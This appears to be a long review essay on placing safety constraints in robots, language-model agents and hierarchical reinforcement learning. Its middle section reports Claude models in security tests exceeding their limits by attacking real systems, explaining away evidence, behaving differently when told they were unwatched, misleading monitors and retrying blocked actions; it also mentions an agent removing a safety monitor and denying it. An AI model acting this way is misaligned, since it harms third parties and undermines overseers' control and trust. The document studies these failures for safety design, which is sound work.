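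The separation is useful because people can see which reason was missing. But the first correction comes only after the assistant has failed someone in danger. In the second case, the part of the system that pursues goals makes a serious moral decision, and an escalation constraint would be safer as long as somebody answers quickly. Jahn and colleagues mention two early implementations, but a full evaluation is still to come.

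GRACE's Moral Module also doesn't belong clearly to one layer, because it applies ranked rules, much like a sequencer, but needs a prediction to determine whether harm is foreseeable.

### How long the robot has to think

The tests of the Ethical Layer involved very slow movement. The "person" walked at about 3 centimetres per second, and the layer made a decision roughly once a second. At that speed, crossing the shorter side of the arena would take more than 80 seconds. Someone walking at 1 metre per second would cross it in 2.5 seconds, which allows two or three decisions. The robot was also more than twice as fast as the "person" it had to intercept, whereas a care robot with a speed limit might be slower than the resident.

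Suppose a resident with dementia walks at 0.5 m/s towards a staircase 4 metres away. She will reach it in 8 seconds. The robot needs 1 second to recognise where she is going and 5 seconds to get in her way, which leaves 2 seconds to find a plan. If it can simulate 60 plans a second, the rate of Winfield's engine, and has ten possible actions at each step, the search takes this long:

| Steps ahead | Plans to simulate | Time needed | Finished within 2 seconds? |
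|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.17 seconds | Yes |
| 2 | 100 | 1.7 seconds | Yes, barely |
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 seconds | No |

With three steps, the robot would finish planning 10 seconds after the resident reached the stairs. The table's times for longer plans are also too low, because these plans take longer to simulate than a single action.

Dennis and colleagues' engine looks only one step ahead, so, as they acknowledge, it can't tell when an action will leave it with only bad choices. A robot might, for example, block the staircase and then have no way to reach a second resident.

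Another approach is to start on the best plan so far and keep revising it. This helped Bremner and colleagues' robot cope with wrong predictions, but Winfield blames constant revision for the dithering. The wheeled robot could change its decision every half second, and in one run it failed to stop a "person" it could easily have reached. The 2017 version of the Ethical Layer imposes an option only if it beats the next best by at least 0.2, which prevents changes over trivial differences. A robot choosing between two people to rescue may also need a record of which rescue it has begun, and Gat's sequencer is the layer that keeps such records.

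### Wrong predictions and missing options

The Ethical Layer uses a very simple model of a person, in which people walk in a straight line to one of the known destinations and stop when the robot comes within half a metre. Bremner and colleagues also assume that people don't know which objects are dangerous. These assumptions were true of the second robot because the researchers had programmed it that way. In a care home, a robot that relied on them would block a cleaner who was walking towards a wet floor to mop it. A resident might step round the robot, or set off again as soon as it leaves.

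Vanderelst and Winfield think the model of the human may be the hardest part of the layer to build. They suggest that a robot with a narrow job needs only a narrow model, and cite a robot shopping assistant that predicts when to approach a customer. That is reasonable for a shop, but a care robot works with people whose illnesses can make their behaviour hard to predict.

Even a perfect simulation can only evaluate the options it is given. In the rescue experiments, the robot could only choose places to walk to, so it could not evaluate calling out a warning, which might have worked sooner and from further away. The published version keeps the list of options short to save time, and drops any point that the robot couldn't reach before the "person". Bremner and colleagues' planner proposes three points on the person's path, a method they admit does not generalise well.

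More options would mean more simulation, so a designer who fixes the missing options makes the shortage of time worse.

### The care robot's predictions

Prediction can help the care robot respect its speed limit, for example by letting it choose a route that avoids the dining room at lunchtime. But prediction can't enforce the limit, because a robot that makes one decision a second and moves at 0.8 m/s travels 80 centimetres between checks. A layer that ranks safety above everything else might also decide to break the limit to reach a falling resident. If the managers want a hard limit, the controller has to enforce it and the simulation has to include it, or the robot will plan rescues it is too slow to carry out.

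When applying the rest-hours constraint, the robot could use prediction to recognise emergencies that no rule lists. It could compare what is likely to happen if it enters the room with what is likely if it waits for the nurse. But if the score includes physical safety and not privacy, even a modest predicted risk could justify opening the door. Dennis and colleagues note that their engine can't adjust its judgement to the context, and they give the conflict between privacy and reporting in the home as a case where this matters.

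The choice of score matters most for deception. Vanderelst and Winfield discuss a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. A health worker estimates the expected benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it. If both are small, the robot accepts a refusal. If they are large, it keeps reminding her. If the score included only those two numbers, hiding the tablet in her dessert could score higher than another reminder, because she would get the benefit without having to agree. The designers would have to count deception as a harm in itself or, as GRACE allows, rule it out before the robot compares outcomes. Either way, the robot would need to predict what a patient will believe, and the button game shows that the same prediction can help a robot mislead her.

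### Mistakes, surprises and dithering

Based on the comparison with human error, we expected a deliberator to make knowledge-based mistakes. The simple model of people and the therapy assistant's silence both fit this prediction well. The assistant stayed silent because none of the reasons it had required it to report danger. As expected, such mistakes are hard to see beforehand.

The choice of the slower "person" fits less well, because the robot had the locations of both and applied its scoring rule as written. This looks more like a rule-based mistake by its designers. When the robot dithered, each decision was sensible at the time, and the failure appeared only in the sequence. None of the predictions covered this, although anyone watching could see it immediately.

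The other two predictions for this layer were that a constraint would drop out of a long context and that the agent would work around it. Neither happened in these experiments, but the experiments were poor tests of both predictions. The Ethical Layer's program applies the same fixed rules in every cycle, so they can't drop out, and it has no goal of its own that the rules obstruct. It acted against the people it was built to protect only when someone with access to the code made it do so.

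## Do language-model agents keep constraints better by trained reflex or by reasoning?

Developers train language models both to refuse some requests in the first few words of a response and to reason at length about whether a policy applies. The quick refusal resembles the habits that Cushman described in people, since it attaches a verdict to a kind of request without storing the reason. The slower method resembles what a nurse does when she recalls her care home's medication policy and works out what it means for a particular resident. A determined attacker can defeat either method, but each also fails in its own way without an attacker.

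### A refusal in the opening words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Safety training makes the model likely to start its response to a harmful request with a refusal. Once it has written "I cannot", it usually completes the refusal.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma before and after safety training. The training had changed the models' choice of the first few tokens much more than their choice of later ones. Before safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to about 69% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to about 2%. Supplying a few opening words therefore reduced harmful answers about as much as safety training did.

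A constraint this shallow works quickly and takes little compute, but it does little to stop a harmful response once the first few tokens are out. Newer training can suppress harmful text further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 for a method that trains the model in stages and 3.3 for standard training. The test responses resembled the training examples, though, so the suppression may not persist as well for unfamiliar kinds of harm.

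Developers can also add fast classifiers that read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The activity at that marker distinguished harmful text from harmless text far better than the activity at the response's own words, and it became more reliable as the response went on. A classifier can therefore detect a harmful response while the model is still writing it. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already done most of it.

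Refusing at the start suits a chatbot better than an agent. A chatbot usually does harm by answering a request that looked harmful when it arrived, but an agent may begin with a permitted task and reach the dangerous step hundreds of actions later, after actions that each look harmless, such as creating an email account.

### Reasoning from a written policy

In December 2024 OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a way to train the slower mechanism. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues gave a model the relevant safety policy with each request and had it reason about how the policy applied. A second model graded the results against the policy. The researchers then removed the policy from the requests and trained the model on the best examples, so that it learned to recall the policy. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a grader that had access to the policy.

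OpenAI's o1 models, which had this training, resisted attempts to trick them better than the earlier GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. A model that had only become more cautious would have refused more of them, so o1 must have become better at telling the two kinds of request apart. But o1 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from reasoning about the policy. The training also doesn't remove all unsafe behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model, the version that existed before this training.

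Reasoning takes time and computation, and it starts from what the model believes. When those beliefs are wrong, reasoning from them can lead to accidents, as it did several times in 2026.

### Four break-ins during security tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Each incident happened during a test in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's public products, which is normal for such tests.

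The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It got onto the internet by its 30th action and soon decided to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It spent more than a thousand actions trying to open an account, and once looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, probably all run by security companies that examine new software. One machine leaked login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

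An internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule. The model used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was a sealed copy, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional company's, and attacked it in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

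An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the test, but a second configuration error stopped it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside system and read one person's private information.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures and accepted the models' apparent belief that they were in a simulation as an explanation. By September it had withdrawn that explanation and considered the behaviour misaligned. It wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

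### Evidence that the model explained away

At its 81st action, Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet. In its next step, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on.

Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized that it was acting on real systems. It showed each piece of evidence from the run, without the surrounding history, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It could evidently recognize such evidence in isolation but interpreted it differently during the task.

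The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers, but about 170 actions later it did so in roughly 15%. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when promised that nobody overseeing it would read the answer (27%, against 13% otherwise).

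When the researchers replayed the moment of decision with stronger signs that the target was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its permitted area in about 45% of replays, much as before. Only a plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it searched for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

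The internal research model reasoned for much longer, but it too explained evidence away. Fresh copies classified 66% of the evidence from its investigation as pointing to the real internet, while the model itself had classified only 31% that way. It reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of replays. When asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300, but it continued the task in 210 of those 225 cases, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. The longer reasoning did not prevent these failures, but Anthropic did not compare long reasoning with short, so the model might have done no better with less.

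Models also make these excuses outside security tests. Anthropic reports that another model, Claude Fable 5, justified price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. In roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes for five recent models, the model did something milder: it recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. In the episodes flagged for Mythos 5, the model's most common argument was that the tests would not check for compliance.

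The effect of an instruction could also fade within a few steps. In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a message restricting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when nothing followed the message, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed, and in 40% when three turns did. The message was still in the context, so this is close to the lapse predicted for deliberators.

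### A mistake, a violation or both

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What stopped or reduced the attack in replays | Closest human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It is simulated | A plain statement that it is real, or a fresh reminder of the limits | Knowledge-based mistake, then probably a violation |
| Internal research model | It is part of a sealed copy of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that it is real, or a permitted way to quit | Knowledge-based mistake |
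| Opus 4.7 | It is real but part of the exercise | Signs that the attack is not authorised | Rule-based mistake |
| Early Opus 4.6 | It is part of the exercise | No replays | Probably a rule-based mistake |

Opus 4.7 is the easiest case to classify. It reasoned that any system with a matching name that it could reach from the exercise network was part of the exercise. That rule works in most such exercises but failed here because of the open connection. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already accepted that it was. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading and browsing. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, the model conceded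 every time that nobody had, but it raised the question itself in only 1.5% of replays.

The internal research model favoured evidence that let it continue, the confirmation bias that James Reason associates with knowledge-based mistakes. Its good behaviour at the end was partly luck, since it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the point where it had recognised the real company.

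Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It started from a false statement in its prompt, and a clear correction mostly worked, both of which suggest a mistake. But it had written down the rule against attacking the real PyPI, and it continued after acknowledging that its target might be real. When the researchers asked it to explain this, it usually took back the admission instead of stopping. That looks more like a half-hearted violation.

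Anthropic tried to settle the question by reading the model's activity. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting the surroundings were real. But the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up, and Anthropic considers the result weak evidence. The most reasonable reading is that Mythos 5 made a mistake and then defended it with the kind of self-serving reasoning that Hare feared in people.

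### Which layer could have stopped it

The surest protection would have been outside the agent, in a test environment cut off from the internet as Anthropic intended, where the agent could not have reached a real company however it reasoned. But many useful agents need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

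Anthropic also ran several of its checks on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. These checks included auto mode, which is a gate in Claude Code, and a language-model monitor that reads the record afterwards.

| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before each action | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| Later monitor that reads the agent's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident |
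| Same monitor without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% | No figure | Flagged nothing |

An agent's excuses for its actions can also mislead the monitor that reads them. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor fixed that problem. But the research model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise, and the monitor detected the harm only because the model eventually wrote about it. A designer would therefore do well to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, though this roughly doubles its cost.

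The gate worked better against Mythos 5, which often tried a similar action after being blocked and was blocked again. Anthropic saw only simple attempts to get around the gate, and did not test enough replays to learn how often such attempts would succeed.

Fast cybersecurity classifiers would have stopped all three incidents within the first 7,000 tokens. But they would have triggered before anything went wrong, because they react to hacking in general and the prompts openly asked for it. Anthropic leaves them off in these tests because they block so much legitimate work. Its newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, also catch the incidents reliably, but this is less impressive because Anthropic built them after the incidents to detect this kind of behaviour.

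The refusal reflex had little chance to help. The models' task was to attack a computer, so refusing at the start would have been a false alarm. The violation was a change of target much later.

### Newer models and the price of caution

Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation with several models, using an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In a second scenario, the task was impossible without testing or breaking out of a restricted area. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

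The first comparison is difficult to interpret because the newer models took seriously harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. A model that knows it is in a simulation isn't hurting anyone, but it may be just as confident in a later case where it is wrong.

Training explains part of the improvement. Some of Anthropic's training tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy. It now calls omitting the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a partly finished Mythos 5 on a wider set of tasks that teach appropriate limits. The model's average score for biased reasoning,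 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released version.

The released version had also learned not to ask unnecessary questions. This makes an assistant more pleasant to use, but a model can't always tell in advance which questions are unnecessary, and a question about permission might have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident.

### What the developers fix and what they leave to judgement

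Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly favours cultivating good judgement over setting clear rules. Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced professional whom an employer trusts to work without a rigid checklist, and it keeps hard constraints for a few extreme cases. The constitution also puts safety and these constraints ahead of Claude's own ethics because, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail.

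OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has also moved towards judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations that their instructions don't cover. The October version centres on five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and its firm limits exist to protect people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, still sees the Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character.

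The Spec requires OpenAI's models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or the prompt describes it as one. Under this rule, Mythos 5 would have had to leave PyPI alone despite its false belief. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. The objection applies here because a model could argue that uploading the package was the plan itself and not a side effect. The rule would also need to keep influencing the model over hundreds of actions, whereas the reminder in Anthropic's replays lost much of its effect after three turns.

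Microsoft's draft code, from September 2026, puts more weight on control. It is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). All four incidents began when a model could not finish its task by the route it had tried or the test had intended, so a model that reliably followed the second requirement would probably have caused less damage. But Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did not describe themselves as working around anything.

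A published rule also has to change what the model does. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin notes that OpenAI had disclosed a troubling case a week before the new version appeared, in which an agent got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards denied it.

The incidents are a reason to prefer fixed rules wherever the model has something to gain from an exception, as long as the rule doesn't depend on a fact the model can dispute. "Do not attack real systems" left Mythos 5 free to decide what was real. "Do not touch any system that is not on this list" would have left it much less to decide, and a gate could have enforced that rule. Judgement is more useful for harms that nobody can list.

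### A resident who refuses her tablet

Suppose the care home's managers tell the robot to make sure that a resident takes her tablet by nine o'clock, and she refuses it. The robot can't complete this task honestly. A trained refusal might stop it from telling her an obvious lie, but might not stop it from silently serving her a dessert with the tablet crushed into it. A robot that reasons could recognise this as deception, but it could also justify it on the grounds that she would want the tablet if she were well, or that serving a dessert isn't lying because it involves no statement.

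The managers could make such excuses less likely by giving the robot a permitted way to fail, such as recording the refusal and calling the nurse. Anthropic similarly told its internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays that started when its target shut down, the model always quit within four turns. In replays that started later, after it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The managers should therefore tell the robot that it can call the nurse before it enters the room.

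## At which level of hierarchical reinforcement learning should a constraint be imposed?

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, researchers can put the same safety rule at different levels of one agent and count how often the agent breaks it. This is harder with a language model, because a single network may refuse, plan and act. Most of the tests use simulated streets and mazes, so they are weak evidence of how often a real robot would break a rule, but they compare placements more directly than the robot experiments and incident reports do.

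### Options

The usual building block is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define by three parts:

- The start set contains the situations in which the agent may begin the option.
- The policy chooses an action in each situation while the option runs.
- The stopping rule gives the probability that the option ends in each situation.

An option for opening a door, for example, can start only where there is a door. Its policy directs the agent to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its stopping rule ends the option once the door is open. A top-level policy picks an option and, when that option ends, picks the next. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step. An option can also time out, but its stopping rule then needs a record of how long the option has been running. Gat assigned this sort of record to the sequencer.

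Designers can build a constraint into any of an option's three parts by removing dangerous situations from its start set, limiting the actions its policy may take, or ending the option when danger appears. They can instead leave the options unchanged and constrain the policy that picks them.

### A limit on average cost

Researchers often state a safety requirement as a constrained decision problem. At each step the agent receives a reward and, if it is doing something unsafe, a cost. Its task is to

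maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designers choose. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use this form for a simulated ant-like robot that walks through a maze. Each step too close to a wall costs 1, and in their simpler maze d is 25 for a run of up to 500 steps.

"Expected" means averaged over many runs, so an agent that incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth would satisfy a limit of 25. That may be acceptable for brushing against walls, but not for knocking residents over. Setting d to zero makes the limit a hard constraint, but it can leave the agent with no permitted policy, because even a robot standing still in a corridor has some chance of tripping somebody.

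### Why a penalty is not enough

A simpler method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks the rule. Besanson uses a short calculation to explain why this can fail. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one earns G if it goes well and loses M if it breaks the rule, which happens with probability ε. The risky action's average reward is

(1 − ε)G − εM

This is above zero whenever ε is less than G / (G + M). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 1,000, the risky action has a positive expected reward if its chance of a violation is below about 0.99%. At a risk of 0.5%, its average reward is 4.95, so over 200 such choices an agent can expect one violation and still have a net reward of 990. Raising the penalty to 10,000 only lowers the threshold to about 0.1%.

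A penalty can work if the designers know the smallest risk the agent will face. If that risk is 0.1%, any penalty above 9,990 makes the risky action not worth taking. But designers rarely know the smallest risk, and Besanson adds that very large penalties make the reward signal numerically harder to handle.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) tested penalties for violations on agents that earned a reward of 1 for crossing a simulated city. On a small map, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 reduced violations during training only from 112 to 99. A violation also ended the run and lost the agent its reward, which may be why the penalty added so little. On a large map, agents learned to reach the goal without a penalty, but not with any of the penalties tested.

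Another method adjusts the penalty automatically, raising it while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. Ascari and colleagues tried this on the large map with a limit of zero. When the penalty adjusted slowly, the agents learned the task but committed about 817 violations during training, and when it adjusted fast, they committed 206 but never reached the goal. Setting the limit to zero therefore doesn't prevent violations while the agent is still learning to meet it.

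### Judging whole options at the top

Ascari and colleagues propose steering the top-level policy away from options that are likely to be unsafe. Their agent has four options, each of which drives to the next intersection in one direction. Their method has three steps:

1. A small logic program uses sensors on the four neighbouring squares to calculate the probability that each single action is safe.
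2. A "safety critic", which learns from the agent's experience, estimates the probability that every action in an option will be safe. An option with ten steps that are each 99% safe would score about 90%.
3. The top-level policy multiplies its preference for each option by the option's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The critic updates its estimates the way Cushman's habit-like system does, so if the pedestrians moved to another road, the critic would need new experience to correct its scores.

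The large map had a military zone that was always forbidden, and in about half the runs pedestrians stood on the shortest route. The small map had pedestrians, and at each step there was a 30% chance that the agent would repeat its previous action instead of taking the one it had chosen. The researchers trained each method ten times, for 500,000 steps each time. The table shows how many fewer violations their method had than each alternative when the critic learned alongside the policy.

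| Alternative | Large map | Small map |
|---|---|---|
| Options with no safety method | 87% fewer | No figure |
| Options with an adjustable penalty | 83% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Options with a fixed penalty | Alternative never learned the task | 79% fewer |
| Single actions, each checked one step ahead | Alternative never learned the task | 75% fewer |

Every method came close to the best possible reward on the small map, so the extra safety reduced reward very little. When the researchers trained the critic beforehand, violations fell to nearly zero on the large map and by 98 or 99% on the small one. But these counts cover training on the task, so they probably leave out any violations that occurred during data collection for the critic.

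Multiplying by a safety score rules out an option only if it has no chance of being safe. Suppose the policy gives a 90% preference to an option that is 10% safe and a 10% preference to one that is 90% safe. Both products are 0.09, so the agent takes the dangerous option half the time. If all the options are equally dangerous, the scores don't change the policy's preferences. This mattered little on the large map, because the researchers assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, so a dangerous option scored close to zero. To impose a hard constraint, designers would have to remove every option below some score and provide a fallback in case none is left.

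### Filtering single actions at the bottom

A shield checks every action an agent takes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a written safety rule and a rough model of the agent's surroundings. They treat the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move. The shield blocks any action after which the agent's safety could no longer be guaranteed.

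One of their examples is a water tank that must never reach 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. If it opens at 94 litres and nothing flows out, the tank could gain 6 litres in those three seconds and reach 100, so the shield doesn't let the valve open above 93. A check that only looked one second ahead would let it open at 94.

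Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in two small grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari submarine game and the tank. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the submarine game, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance. Most shields took two seconds or less to compute.

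The guarantee holds only as long as the surroundings behave as the model allows. If something happens that the model rules out, such as a leak that drains the tank too fast, the shield in the published construction enters a "paradise state" in which it permits every action. Designers of a care robot would instead want the robot to stop or call for help when its model turns out to be wrong.

The action-level method in Ascari and colleagues' comparison looked only one step ahead, which left too little time to brake when the agent had inertia. A shield like the tank's could have allowed for inertia if someone had modelled it. The small-map result therefore favours looking further ahead, which is not quite the same as favouring the top level. Options made it possible to look further ahead without a model.

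The top level can't respond to a new danger until the current option ends, however far ahead it plans. If a care robot moves at 0.8 m/s and its top-level policy checks for danger only between 5-second options, the robot travels 4 metres between checks. A filter that runs ten times a second would check for danger every 8 centimetres.

De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, avoid this gap by rechecking each option at every time step. Their simulated car has options for changing speed and for changing lanes, which takes about 5 seconds. An option can begin only if its predicted end point is safe, and it stops as soon as that is no longer true. An emergency option that slows the car as fast as possible is always available. The cars with options never crashed during training or evaluation, but neither did cars without options that had the same limits on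 their single actions, so the result is better evidence for those limits than for the options. The options did make lane changes smoother and more consistent.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) also imposes safety constraints at the lowest level of the hierarchy. Each agent's skills contain a control barrier function like the one described for fast controllers.

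### Safe destinations and safe steps

Gorbov and colleagues tested the same agent with safety constraints at the top level, at the bottom level and at both. The top-level policy picks a nearby subgoal, and a lower-level policy moves the robot towards it. A learned cost model estimates whether a place is safe, and training steers the top level towards safe subgoals. Training the lower level also uses a learned world model, which predicts where the robot's next actions would lead.

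Imposing the constraint at the top level substantially reduced violations. Without a constraint at the bottom level, though, violations varied more from run to run, because the robot could break the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal. Constraining both levels gave the best result. This is the most direct evidence in these studies on where to impose a constraint, but it comes from one maze and five training runs per version.

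The same maze shows why a low cost is not enough. The table compares the two-level method with several single-level agents.

| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Average cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, safety at both | 88% | 15.2 |
| SafeDreamer, one level with a world model | 0% | 13 |
| CUP, one level | 0% | 6.8 |
| TD3LAG, one level with an adjustable penalty | 13% | 133 |
| The same with easier subgoals after failures | 38% | 84 |

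SafeDreamer and CUP kept their costs low mainly because the robot stayed where it was.

Gorbov and colleagues write that their method met the cost limit of 25 consistently across runs, but their figures suggest otherwise. They report an average cost of 15.2 with a spread of 17.3. Costs can't be negative, so if all five runs had stayed within the limit, their standard deviation would be at most about 13. If 17.3 is the standard deviation across runs, at least one run went over the limit.

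The cost model also has to learn where the dangers are. After 30,000 random steps it recognised only 20 to 30% of the hazardous places in the maze, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become reasonably accurate. Brushing against walls during training is acceptable for a simulated ant, but a robot in a care home shouldn't have to bump into residents to learn to avoid them.

### Dividing a budget between levels

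Small risks add up over a task. If a robot uses 20 options, each with an independent 1% risk of a violation, the risk for the whole task is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep the total at 1%, each option can have a risk of only about 0.05% if the risk is divided equally. It could also be divided unequally, with 0.09% for each of ten difficult options and 0.01% for each of ten easy ones.

Such small shares are hard to verify. A tester needs about 300 trials without a violation to be 95% confident that an option's risk is below 1%, and about 6,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.05%.

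A budget is much easier to divide when the agent knows in advance how much each action will use. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025), the upper level of a maintenance-planning agent decides what fraction of the budget to spend, and the lower level can choose only work that fits within that amount, so the agent can't exceed its annual or long-term budget. A safety budget measured in risk can't offer the same guarantee, because an agent that takes what it thinks is a 0.05% risk usually sees nothing happen and can't tell whether the risk was really 0.5%.

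Steps near a wall are easier to budget for, since the agent can count them as they occur. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives the agent its remaining budget as an input for choosing actions, and updates that budget as the agent uses it. The agent can have separate budgets, such as for collisions and battery charge, and must stay within all of them. Gorbov and colleagues' top level doesn't track how much of the limit has been used. It compares future cost with the full limit, so a robot that has already used 20 of its limit of 25 could plan to use 25 more and still pass the check.

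Another approach is to count the same cost at both levels. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) does this and proves that the two levels' expected totals agree. This ensures that no cost goes uncounted, though it doesn't by itself set a share for each option.

### When the levels get in each other's way

A top-level policy can choose a subgoal that the level below cannot safely reach. In Gorbov and colleagues' early tests, the top level chose safe places behind obstacles, so the lower level had to find a long way round. They corrected this by having the top level also estimate the cost of the rest of the run for each subgoal. A shield can create the same problem. If it stops a care robot at a bedroom door without passing the reason to the top level, the robot may keep choosing the same room. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield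 that avoids this for single actions by giving the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. Start sets can similarly limit which options the agent can choose.

In their other version, the shield replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it, and the agent may learn to rely on the correction. If the designers give the original choice the reward earned by the replacement, the agent has no reason to avoid unsafe choices. If they penalize the original choice instead, the agent may learn to avoid unsafe choices, but this is not guaranteed. In both cases, an agent that took no unsafe actions with the shield could still take them without it, so Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield must stay on after training.

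Options that are safe separately can be unsafe in sequence. Suppose one option takes the care robot along a corridor and ends beside a doorway at 0.8 m/s, and another turns it into the room, a turn that is safe only below 0.3 m/s. The designers could exclude higher speeds from the second option's start set or make the first option slow down before it ends. Ascari and colleagues' critic would not detect the problem because it stops counting when an option ends, so an option that ends in front of an unavoidable hazard can score as well as one that ends in the open.

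Ending every option at rest would make many handovers safer, but it would also slow the agent down. In a simulation by Sutton and colleagues, one option moved a weight to a halfway point and another moved it to the target. The task took more than 200 steps when the weight had to stop halfway, and 121 when the agent could switch options early.

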